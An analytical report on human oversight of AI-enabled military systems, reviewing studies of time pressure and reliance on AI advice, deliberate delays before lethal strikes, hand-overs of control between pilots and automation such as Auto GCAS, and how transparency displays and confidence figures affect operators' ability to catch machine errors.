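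The experiment also differs from military work in that its participants came from a university laboratory's pool and an online platform, they had no training with the chatbot, and nobody would die if they were wrong. A trained crew might do better. But the chatbot was wrong about half the time, and a fielded system should fail much less often, so its operators would have fewer reminders to be suspicious.

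Hua and colleagues tested a task closer to checking an image. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They changed their answers on 17.7% of trials after looking for two seconds and 14.8% after ten. Some of this difference is expected, because a hurried first answer is more often wrong and so disagrees more often with a good system. Final accuracy averaged 78.9%, better than the 65.3% people managed alone but well below the system's 92.3%.

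Participants did not accept significantly more of the system's errors when hurried. But the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. On those errors, participants' accuracy fell by 44% from their first answer to their last when they saw the faces for two seconds, and by 31% when they saw them for ten. Participants also had unlimited time to answer once the faces had disappeared, whereas a reviewer with a long queue may have too little time to think.

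Other experiments mostly find more reliance under pressure. In a pathology task reported in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's confidence in their answers barely changed. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people's use of AI advice less appropriate. But *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no greater dependence on automation under high time pressure. The automated aid was only 85% reliable and people were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to rely on it. Earlier studies that found an effect had also hurried people much more.

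The closest military evidence is the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, in which 236 cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets changed it a little over half as often as a comparable group of civilians. They were also nearly twice as likely to change it when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, which is some sign of calibrated trust. But every cadet was under time pressure, and the effect of the two time limits can't be separated from that of image difficulty. The experiment therefore can't show how much a minute to think would have improved the cadets' judgment.

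When there is no time to check a good system's advice, relying on it more is often right. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who frequently used the chatbot got 71.3% of puzzles right under time pressure when its advice was correct, more than double the score of hurried people working alone. The danger is greatest when the conditions that hurry the crew also make the machine less reliable, as a massed attack with decoys easily could.

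### Speed against deliberate delay

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People who accept this disagree about whether to remove the human from some decisions or slow the machine down.

The Cipher Brief's article argues that software can cut the time spent observing and interpreting to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person decides. An opponent that let its machines decide would then be orders of magnitude faster. The article's best evidence is from cyber defence. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its first observed exploitation fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026.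 If a defender waits until the next day for someone to approve a repair, attackers may already have exploited the flaw.

The article would keep people in some decisions, but it argues that a reviewer who cannot verify the machine's work adds delay without adding safety, which is worse than either real review or open autonomy. Commanders should therefore slow the system or narrow its scope until review is possible, or else admit that the decision is effectively autonomous and control it accordingly. The argument is good, but it needs a sensible standard of verification. An officer can know that a friendly helicopter took off two minutes ago without reconstructing the classifier's reasoning. The article acknowledges that reviewers do catch obvious errors of a kind that AI systems are prone to make.

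ARI proposes that at least five seconds must pass between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting attack. The rule would not apply to systems that intercept incoming munitions, and commanders could waive it for operational need. ARI takes the figure mainly from studies of drivers resuming control of automated cars. Drivers need about three seconds to gain even a minimal grasp of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. ARI concedes that too long a delay could give an advantage to Chinese or Russian systems that don't wait.

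On this evidence, five seconds is a weak safeguard. A driver only has to look up and see the road, but an officer may have to work out whether a radio signal really belongs to the boat in a satellite image. ARI also treats ten seconds as the point at which waiting becomes harmful, because combat identification suffered when position updates were about ten seconds late. That delay was in the data link, so the finding shows that old data leads to mistakes but is little guide to how long a person should spend thinking about fresh data.

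The rule would also miss the worst cases. The reviewers with 10,000 recommendations have 58 seconds for each, more than ten times what the rule requires. ARI cites the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado, in which it says the operator had less than ten seconds. But the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the rule excludes systems that intercept those. The exclusion would have let a crew fire at once because of the mistake that the delay was supposed to give them time to catch.

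Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, give a more general defence of delay. They accept that human involvement takes time, but say it can allow "more accurate discernment", because only people can weigh whether an attack would be proportionate. However, people don't always use extra time to make better decisions. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first answer than those who didn't, but used the AI's advice less appropriately.

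Extra time helps most when a person can use it to get information the machine lacks. Gupta discusses the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed 168 people. A preliminary Pentagon review indicated that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error about the location. A former official said the site had likely been on US target lists for years, and it is unclear whether Maven nominated it. To find the error, a reviewer would have needed a recent image of the site and time to request it. Five more seconds with the same record would not have helped. If the site had been listed for years, there was plenty of time to request an image.

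The case for speed is strong when physics or an enemy sets the deadline, as with an incoming missile, and much weaker when a commander could extend it, as with a quota or a planning cycle. Mobile targets fall in between, because a vehicle that will drive away in four minutes leaves time to look but not to wait for tomorrow's satellite pass.

### Ways to gain time

Detecting a missile earlier gives the officer more time to decide, but the gain is smaller for faster missiles. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds 3.3 seconds against the slower missile in the example and 1.1 against the faster one. To give the officer 53 seconds against the faster missile, the radar would have to detect it at 75 km instead of 25. A missile flying just above the sea may still be below the ship's horizon at that range, in which case an aircraft would have to detect it, and relaying the data would add latency.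 Distant objects are also harder to identify, and if earlier warnings mean more false alarms, the crew may learn to ignore warnings.

Warning the crew that an attack is likely can help even if nobody can detect the missile sooner. The plant operators Bainbridge describes came in early to get a feel for the process, and an officer who has followed the local air traffic for twenty minutes will need less time to recognise what doesn't belong. The crew also needs early warning of problems with the machine. Annett and Giordano want any anomaly in its logic or sensors to produce a signal in time for someone to respond. For example, a notice that one sensor has been unreliable since noon is far more useful before the missile appears than after.

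Against the faster missile, human judgment can enter the decision to fire only if the captain authorises the system in advance, when there is time to think. The captain might spend ten minutes deciding that the system may engage anything approaching from the north at more than 600 metres per second while the airspace is closed to friendly aircraft. Like the rule set at dusk, this permission can go out of date, so it should lapse when the airspace reopens, and in any case after about an hour. If the captain renews it every hour without thinking, the renewal involves little human judgment.

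A smaller queue gives reviewers time without any change in the weapon. A commander could ask the software for 1,000 recommendations instead of 10,000, or find 200 reviewers instead of 20. Either would allow nearly ten minutes for each recommendation. If neither is possible, reviewers could divide their time unevenly. Spending 30 seconds on each of 9,000 routine cases would leave just over five minutes for each of the other 1,000. But something has to decide which cases are routine, and if the same software does it, the error it is most confident about will get the 30 seconds. Mixing some randomly chosen cases into the longer review would help to catch this. (How the screen should present each case to make approval a real decision is a separate problem.)

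A system can often begin with a reversible step, such as turning a camera towards an unknown boat, hailing it by radio or moving the ship away, while the officer considers whether to fire. The machine can take such steps at its own speed because a mistaken radio call does little harm. They may also produce new information, such as a reply from a fisherman. Some non-lethal steps are risky, however. Switching on a powerful radar can give away the ship's position, and aiming a gun at another navy's vessel may start the fight that the delay was meant to avoid.

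Finally, designers have to choose what the system does if time runs out before anyone decides. If it does nothing, an unfinished review of a building causes a delay of at most a day. This default also makes it easier for an unsure reviewer to hold out for better evidence, because they don't have to persuade anyone before the deadline. A ship under missile attack may need a system that fires unless somebody objects, but then a late message or a distracted officer has the same effect as approval.

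## Passing control between operator and machine

Many military tasks, such as flying an aircraft or listening for radio calls, last for minutes or hours, unlike the single decision to fire at a missile or hold fire. Control of these longer tasks may pass between person and machine several times. In a voluntary hand-over, the person starts the change or agrees to it. In a forced hand-over, the machine takes the task or gives it back without the person's agreement. Some systems fall in between, such as one that announces it will take over in five seconds unless the pilot objects.

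A voluntary hand-over takes attention, because the pilot has to notice the suggestion, judge whether it makes sense and press something to respond. A system that offers help to overloaded pilots tends to make these suggestions when they have the least attention to spare. If twelve suggestions arrive in ten minutes and each takes four seconds to answer, the pilot spends 48 seconds answering them, mostly during the busiest minutes.

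The pilot spends no time deciding on a forced hand-over, but has to find out afterwards what has changed. A pilot who hasn't noticed that the software now handles the radio may answer a call that the software has already answered. If the software has given the radio back and the pilot hasn't noticed, calls go unanswered.

Earlier research supports both methods. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Chen and Barnes as evidence that forced hand-overs increased workload and reduced trust among people controlling unmanned aircraft. It also cites Casner and Schooler, who argued that forced hand-overs can be vital when an operator is incapacitated or slow to respond.

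### The Army aviator experiment

Vogl and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested hand-over method and display together. The 24 participants were rated Army aviators who averaged about 2,590 flight hours. Each did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: pressing a button when one of four lights came on, retuning a radio when they heard their own callsign, holding a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and pumping fuel between tanks to keep two of them near a set level.

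Software could take over any of these tasks based on an estimate of the pilot's workload. It calculated the estimate from the current demands of the four tasks, not from the pilot's heartbeat or eyes. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the software picked the task whose automation would reduce the workload most, and when it fell below a lower threshold, the software picked a task to give back. The researchers set the software to score about 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on the joystick task, similar to a novice or slightly better.

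In the voluntary runs, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot could ignore it. In the forced runs, the software moved tasks by itself, and pilots could neither hand one over nor take one back. The transparent display added a panel showing the workload estimate and the two lines, and it let pilots adjust to some extent how the software made its choices. The opaque display had only the switches. Every pilot flew all four combinations for ten minutes each, in varying orders. The researchers sometimes froze the simulation and asked the pilot what was going on. They also recorded performance, heart activity, pupil size and gaze, and had pilots fill in questionnaires after each run.

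The study then tested three groups of measures, covering workload, situation awareness and trust. Here, the effect size η² is the share of variation a design feature accounts for once differences between pilots are set aside.

The display affected workload (p = .002, η² = .35), and the researchers concluded that the transparent panel raised it. The hand-over method had no reliable effect on workload by itself (p = .205). Both affected awareness, the hand-over method (p < .001, η² = .58) more strongly than the display (p = .005, η² = .29), and the researchers reported better awareness with voluntary hand-overs and opaque displays. Voluntary hand-overs also improved the trust measures (p = .002, η² = .34), but transparency did not reliably raise them (p = .098). The panel's effects on workload (p = .006) and awareness (p = .012) depended on the hand-over method.

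Vogl and colleagues rank the opaque display with voluntary hand-overs as the best combination and the transparent display with forced hand-overs as the worst. They advise the Army to make opaque displays and voluntary hand-overs the default, and to provide explanations in training or when a pilot asks for them. They would keep forced hand-overs for emergencies such as an imminent collision.

### Testing the advice

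The advice about displays is hard to reconcile with the study's own averages. The researchers put a minus sign in front of some scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload or more trust. The table below removes those minus signs, so higher task scores mean better performance.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
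| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Fuel score | 77.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Perceiving the current state (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding it (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
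| Rated trust in the software's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

With the panel, pilots multitasked more efficiently and handled the warning lights slightly better. The display reliably affected only these two of the ten workload measures. Vogl and colleagues describe both as getting worse, possibly because they misread scores whose signs they had reversed. Pilots' own workload ratings did not differ reliably between displays.

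From the workload measures, a statistical classifier identified with 96.9% accuracy which display a pilot had been using, so the panel clearly affected those measures. But this doesn't show that the panel was a burden, because a classifier can separate two groups equally well whether one is doing better or worse than the other.

The awareness results have a similar problem. The researchers credit the opaque display with helping pilots anticipate what comes next, but the average anticipation score was higher with the panel (0.63) than without it (0.29). This difference may matter less than it seems, since one of the sample questions asked only how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. Pilots did understand the current state better without the panel (0.78 against 0.70), which is the best evidence for the opaque display. The study gives little reason to make opaque displays the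 default, but it doesn't show that transparent ones should be either, because it tested a single panel, which mostly showed how busy the pilot was.

The evidence for consent is better. The clearest practical gain in the study was in the radio score, which averaged 69 in voluntary runs and 44 in forced ones (p < .001). Pilots who could choose may have given the radio to the software when they were least able to handle it. Understanding was also higher with voluntary hand-overs, at 0.84 against 0.64, but one of the sample questions asked which tasks had been automated, which is easier to answer for someone who operated the switches. Perception of the current state, another part of awareness, was slightly lower with voluntary hand-overs (p = .020).

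The trust result is weaker than it looks from the overall p-value alone. Neither part of the trust questionnaire showed a significant difference. After the researchers corrected for multiple tests, the only individual trust measure that remained significant was how much pilots looked at the fuel task while the software was running it (p = .049). They looked less in voluntary runs, which the researchers took as a sign of calibrated trust. But the software was only about 80% reliable, so looking less was not obviously wise. The researchers also kept its reliability constant, so they couldn't see whether trust rose and fell with performance.

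The experiment also can't separate the effect of consent from the effect of being able to take a task back, because pilots in the forced runs had neither. If they were bothered by being locked out rather than by not being asked, a system that takes over without asking but lets the pilot reverse the change at once might do nearly as well as one that asks. A fifth kind of run could have tested this.

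Forty minutes at a simple simulator is also a short time to form trust, particularly since nobody could crash. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023 in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, and treat trust as something that changes over a long campaign. On present evidence, asking for the pilot's consent is a sensible default when the pilot is alert and ignoring an offer of help would mean, at worst, a few busy minutes.

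### Why pilots accept a system that seizes control

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014, takes control without requiring the pilot's consent. It is meant for pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have fainted in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), which was sponsored by the manufacturer, explains that the pilot can override the system but doesn't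 have to do anything to trigger it.

Asking the pilot for permission first would defeat the purpose, because an unconscious pilot cannot agree and a disoriented one may see no need to. Earlier systems gave a warning and left the recovery to the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that these systems were prone to false alarms, and that a pilot could fail to recognise the warning or respond with the wrong manoeuvre.

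In December 2025, when Taiwan's F-16Vs did not yet have Auto GCAS, one of their pilots fainted and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. According to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), he regained consciousness after another pilot radioed him repeatedly, and he pulled up in time. If he had been flying lower, the calls would probably have come too late.

Pilots nevertheless met the idea with "fierce resistance", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from ASASI, a society of air safety investigators. Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, recalls in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots did not at first like a system that takes full control of the aircraft.

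Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base to find out what had changed their minds. The main reason the pilots gave was that the system avoided false alarms, meaning it did not take over when they had the situation under control. The engineers had achieved this by measuring when a takeover would annoy a pilot. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to.

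The engineers used these flights to derive a "nuisance budget", which is the time the system has to act between the point where a pilot would no longer consider a takeover a nuisance and the last point where the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. The budget is in seconds because height is a poor guide to danger. An aircraft 500 metres up would reach the ground in ten seconds if it were descending at 50 metres per second, but in only two at 250.

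The takeover can come late only if the pull-up is aggressive. A gentle pull-up would have to start sooner, when many pilots would still be planning to recover by themselves. The manoeuvre also resembled what pilots learn in training, which the test pilots said helped them trust it. Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of takeover, so the pilot can see it coming. The pilots had also watched the system work in tests. Its designers aimed to prevent 98% of the kinds of ground collision that had happened before.

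These findings come from interviews with 15 people, and the researchers had no comparison with an Auto GCAS that intervened earlier or more gently. Test pilots also know far more about a system's limits than most of the pilots who later fly with it. But the explanation is plausible because it matches the designers' priorities, in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision.

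Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of ground collisions but interrupts so often that a third of pilots turn it off. It would then prevent about 65% across the fleet. A version that waits longer and prevents only 90%, but that every pilot leaves on, would save more lives.

Knowing that Auto-GCAS has saved pilots probably matters more to squadron pilots than it did to the test pilots. The case study of the test pilots ran from 2012 to 2014, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, and the Air Force introduced the system in September 2014. It saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The manufacturer has since credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip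 Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study. The interviews covered, among other subjects, the stories pilots had heard about the system.

The count of saves comes from a company that sells the system, and it leaves out needless takeovers and any crashes the system failed to prevent. But a single save can be unusually persuasive. If a pilot is unconscious in a dive and the aircraft recovers by itself, it would almost certainly have crashed without the system.

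Pilots can also trust Auto GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively, and that the arrows could help them do so by showing how close to the ground they can go. A former Taiwanese F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS cannot work if the aircraft's mission computer fails, because it depends on that computer's data.

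### When a machine may take control without asking

Auto GCAS and the Army experiment are consistent with each other. In the experiment, the software took tasks from alert pilots who might reasonably have preferred to keep them, did those tasks only moderately well and did not return them when asked. Auto GCAS acts when the pilot has almost certainly lost the ability to act, does something nearly every pilot would want, and the pilot can override it.

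Let *r* be the chance, when the machine acts, that the danger is real and the person would not have dealt with it. Ignoring the effect on later use, taking over does more good than harm if

*r × harm prevented > (1 − r) × harm done by a needless takeover*

Waiting raises *r*, because a pilot in a steep dive at 3,000 metres may be attacking a target, but one who is still diving at the last moment when recovery is possible is probably unconscious or disoriented. Besides avoiding annoyance, late intervention lets the machine use the pilot's failure to act as evidence. The F-35A's system makes this more explicit by prompting the pilot and taking over only if there is no response, according to Host in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*.

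A needless takeover by Auto GCAS usually does little harm, since the pilot loses a few seconds and perhaps a bombing run. But if a weapon fires needlessly without its crew's approval, it can kill people, and the shot can't be undone. A Patriot battery designed to assume that a silent crew was incapacitated, and to fire, would have made the same mistakes in 2003, only sooner. The record of Auto GCAS is therefore poor evidence for letting a weapon override its crew.

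The machine must also be able to recognise the danger reliably. This is harder with enemy missiles than with the ground, which is mapped and fixed, because missiles move and the enemy may use deception. The Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin are working on Have Remy, a project in which AI would help fighters avoid surface-to-air missiles much as Auto GCAS helps them avoid the ground, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance*.

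A pilot who has fainted would want the aircraft to evade an approaching missile, but missile warnings can be false far more often than a terrain map is wrong. If ten in every eleven alarms were false, as in the earlier example of a warning sensor, pilots would soon switch the system off. An enemy could also provoke turns to break up an attack. If the best evasive turn starts early, the machine cannot wait to see whether the pilot responds. A forced turn might still be defensible when several sensors agree and the pilot has not reacted to a warning. For an alert pilot, a recommended turn would be safer until flight tests have shown how often the system is wrong.

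People can also consent in advance. Pilots who leave Auto GCAS on have in effect agreed to a takeover that they won't be able to discuss when it happens. A captain who authorises a ship's defences to fire at fast missiles for an hour does something similar, but also accepts the risk on behalf of any aircraft that the system might mistake for a missile. Advance consent is more meaningful if the person has seen or felt the takeover in training and has a real choice about leaving the system on, which pilots in the forced runs of the Army experiment did not have.

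### Giving control back

After Auto GCAS averts a collision, it returns control whether or not the pilot is ready. In 2016 it saved a student who had fainted while training with the Arizona Air National Guard. The system rolled his F-16 upright and pulled up until the jet had cleared the terrain, according to Air Force Reserve Command. He says in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* that he woke disoriented and needed perhaps 30 seconds to bring the jet under control.

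He survived those 30 seconds because the system had left the aircraft in a state that needed little immediate attention. A system returning control should keep the machine in such a state for at least as long as the slowest person is likely to need. The studies of automated cars that ARI relies on suggest that alert drivers need about seven seconds to understand the road again. Someone who has just been unconscious may need several times that, so a machine that always returns control after seven seconds would sometimes return it to a person who is not yet able to take over.

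If the task allows it, the machine should keep control until the operator does something that shows they are ready to take over. Pressing a button is weak evidence, since people press buttons to silence alarms. Reading back a heading or choosing the next waypoint would be better, because it requires some grasp of the situation. If the operator does not respond, the machine should continue with something safe, such as flying level, high enough to clear the terrain.

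The person also needs to know what happened while the machine had control. In the Army experiment, pilots understood the current state less well in the forced runs, although they were awake throughout. The machine could send a short message listing which tasks it took over, why, and what it left unfinished. For the radio, the message might include the new frequency and a call that still needs an answer. On a ship whose defences have been firing automatically, the officer would first want to know which missiles are still approaching and which interceptors are already in the air. The machine should hand back control between engagements if it can, because an officer who takes over halfway through one may fire twice at the same missile or assume somebody else has dealt with it.

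Two pilots avoid this kind of confusion by saying aloud who has the controls and waiting for the other to confirm. A machine can follow the same rule if it keeps the task until the person confirms, and if the display always shows who has it. Vogl and colleagues ask for clear justifications after forced hand-overs and a rapid way for the pilot to re-engage. The pilot should also be able to re-engage during a takeover, since the machine may have wrongly judged the pilot unwell.

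Designers also have to stop tasks from bouncing back and forth. If software takes over the radio when a pilot's estimated workload rises above 60 and returns it when the estimate falls below 58, taking over the radio may lower the estimate enough to trigger its return, which raises workload again. A pilot could receive the same task five times in two minutes. Setting the lower threshold well below the upper one prevents most of this switching, and a minimum time between hand-overs helps with the rest. Neither measure should stop a pilot from taking a task back.

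In some tasks, the machine has no safe state in which to wait for an operator to take over. During a long missile attack, new decisions arise every minute, and an officer who takes over has to understand the situation while it is changing. The crew could have a second officer follow events closely enough to step in, but this is expensive and requires someone to stay attentive with little to do. Otherwise the machine will have to keep the task until there is a lull, and the captain who authorises its use should know this before switching it on.

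## Choosing what the system shows its operator

An operator who has to approve a recommendation or take back a task relies on the information on the screen, which takes time to read. If an officer has 12 seconds to judge an approaching missile and each item on the display takes two seconds to read, reading six items takes all the available time. Extra information may also not help, as with the Army aviators who understood their situation slightly less well when a panel displayed the software's estimate of their workload. Designers therefore have to work out which items help an operator tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

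### What, why and what next

Many military studies of transparency use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, published in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model sets out what a system must reveal about itself to support each of the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating). Level 1 covers what the system is doing and proposes to do. Level 2 covers why, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the prediction is.

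Suppose that software recommends sending a reconnaissance drone to a bridge through a valley to the north instead of straight there.

| Level | Question | What the operator might see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system doing? | Drone 2 will photograph the bridge by 14:30. It is at the airfield with a full battery. Proposed route: north. |
| 2 | Why? | The direct route is 15 km shorter but passes an enemy radar. The northern route avoids the radar. |
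| 3 | What does it expect, and how sure is it? | Arrival at 14:20. About eight in ten such flights arrive by 14:30, and headwinds delay most of the others. |

With level 1 alone, the operator can see that the drone is taking a detour but can't tell whether the software has a good reason. Level 2 gives the reason, so an operator who knows that artillery destroyed the radar this morning can reject the detour. Level 3 shows that the plan has only ten minutes to spare, which matters if the photographs will be useless after 14:30.

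A display doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. This is reasonable when there is no time to check the reasons, but the operator then has to trust that the radar is still there. A display can also show reasons through icons. In one design they describe, a vehicle's icon is larger if it can reach the target sooner and fainter if it is less suited to the task, so an operator can see at a glance why the software didn't select the nearest vehicle.

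If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, trust in it should fall, so Chen and colleagues don't expect trust to rise with transparency. A design team that treats higher trust ratings as success will end up choosing displays that reassure people.

### What changed when researchers varied the levels

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students used displays that the researchers had designed in consultation with the Australian defence organisation. On each of 200 missions, participants had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Software recommended one of the two, and the recommendation was wrong on a quarter of the missions.

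For half the missions, the display gave the software's priorities and little else, which is roughly level 1. For the other half, it added levels 2 and 3 by showing how the software had scored each vehicle, which conditions (such as rain) it had included, and how much it expected them to matter.

| | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
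| Time to reach a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Rated trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in rejections. The fuller display made people quicker and better at accepting good advice, but no better at refusing bad advice. With either display, they would have accepted about seven wrong recommendations in 100 missions. Their trust rose slightly, although the software was equally reliable throughout.

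By the same averages, participants chose the right vehicle on about 83% of missions with the sparse display and 87% with the fuller one. In practice trials without advice, they had been right 83% of the time. The comparison is rough because the practice came first, but it suggests that advice without reasons mainly saved them a couple of seconds.

The fuller display did contain the evidence of each error. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the software's graph. Participants had to compare the two and notice the missing symbol. A separate program that compared them and printed "rain on this route not included" might have helped more than the graph did.

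*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) also found that more transparency raised acceptance of correct advice, from 88% to 94%, with no reliable change in rejections of wrong advice. But *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), which tested an agent that was wrong on three missions in eight, found that people were best at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when they had all three levels of transparency. Their response times and workload did not suffer. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports a follow-up in which people again performed best with the most information but took longer to respond.

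The 2022 systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* cites studies in which transparency improved both acceptances and rejections, and others in which it sped up responses to hazards. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues used nearly the same task as the 2024 experiment and found that a fuller display made decisions faster but no more accurate. However, they did find an improvement in accuracy when they pooled their work to date.

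Fuller displays probably help people use a fairly good system. The evidence that they help people catch its mistakes is weaker, and catching mistakes is the main reason for having a supervisor. Most participants in the drone experiments were also students who had no other tasks during the experiment. Experts in more realistic simulators, such as those for nuclear plants and ships, have generally performed better with more transparency, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*.

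### Information that exposes an error

Designers can judge a displayed item by asking whether it would look different if the recommendation were wrong. A statement such as "The northern route offers the best balance of safety and speed" would appear whether the route was good or bad, so it may persuade the operator but gives them no reason to be more confident in the recommendation.

Suppose 25 recommendations in 100 are wrong, and a warning appears on 20 of those and on 6 of the 75 correct ones. Then 20 of the 26 recommendations with a warning are wrong, compared with 5 of the 74 without one. An operator who sees the warning has good reason to stop. If the system gives a fluent justification for all 100, an operator who reads it still faces a one-in-four chance that the recommendation is wrong.

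For the drone route, it would help the operator to see the age and source of the data, since the radar report might be nine hours old and come from a single intercepted signal. The display could also report missing sensors, for instance that the weather station in the valley stopped reporting at noon, so the wind forecast is a guess. It could mention other interpretations of the signal, which might have come from a civilian weather radar. Finally, it could warn that conditions are outside those in testing. If nobody has flown this drone in freezing fog, its record of arriving on time is weak evidence that it will do so in today's fog.

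However, such an item can do harm if its meaning is unclear. The 2018 paper describes an experiment in which software recommended changes to a convoy's route. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and some saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour. Giving the reason improved their decisions and made them less inclined to accept changes uncritically. When the age was added, participants performed about as badly as those who had seen no reason.

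The researchers suspect that participants didn't know how to interpret the age. In the hour since a fog report, the fog might have lifted or thickened. The display should therefore say what the age implies, for example "fog report 1 h old, fog here usually clears in 40 min". In a second experiment, when participants had information about both routes, giving reasons made little difference overall but seemed to harm people prone to complacency.

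Colour coding can spare the operator some of this interpretation. In a study that Chen and colleagues describe, green, yellow and red marked how reliable each source of information was, given factors such as its age. When the task became demanding, people with these markings coped better than people who had the same decision aid without them. But every addition also gives the operator more to learn. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) warns that displays meant to explain an AI system bring complexities of their own, which can compromise human control.

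### When a confidence figure helps

Many systems can attach a confidence figure to each output, such as "truck, 90%". The figure is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose a system reports 90% on each of 200 identifications. If 180 are correct, officers can use the figure to decide how carefully to check the next one. If only 140 are correct, officers who believe the figure will expect 20 errors when there are 60, and will check too lightly to catch many of them.

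The system's reported confidence must match its accuracy in each condition, not only on average. The image classifier in the earlier example was right 99% of the time over open desert and 70% over a smoky town. If it classifies equal numbers of images from both places and always reports 85% confidence, that figure is close to its average accuracy, but it can lead operators to check more than they need to in the desert and too little in the town.

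A classifier's confidence figure is least dependable outside the conditions in which it was tested. A classifier that has learned only tanks, trucks and cars may have to divide its confidence among those three for any image, so it could label a combine harvester a truck with 95% confidence. If the system can detect that an image is unlike anything in the tests, the display should replace the figure with a warning.

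Even an accurate figure may not improve decisions. In the 2024 drone experiment, about half of the participants also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the software's advice was right exactly that often. On average, they did no better than participants without the labels. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that they did pay attention to the labels. When the software was only somewhat confident, they rejected 74% of its wrong recommendations instead of 64%, but accepted 87% of its correct ones instead of 91%.

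The 60% figure may explain this. Someone who can't check the advice should still follow it when choosing between two vehicles, because it is right more often than not. The label could help only by prompting participants to check the advice better, but they apparently became more suspicious without getting much better at finding errors.

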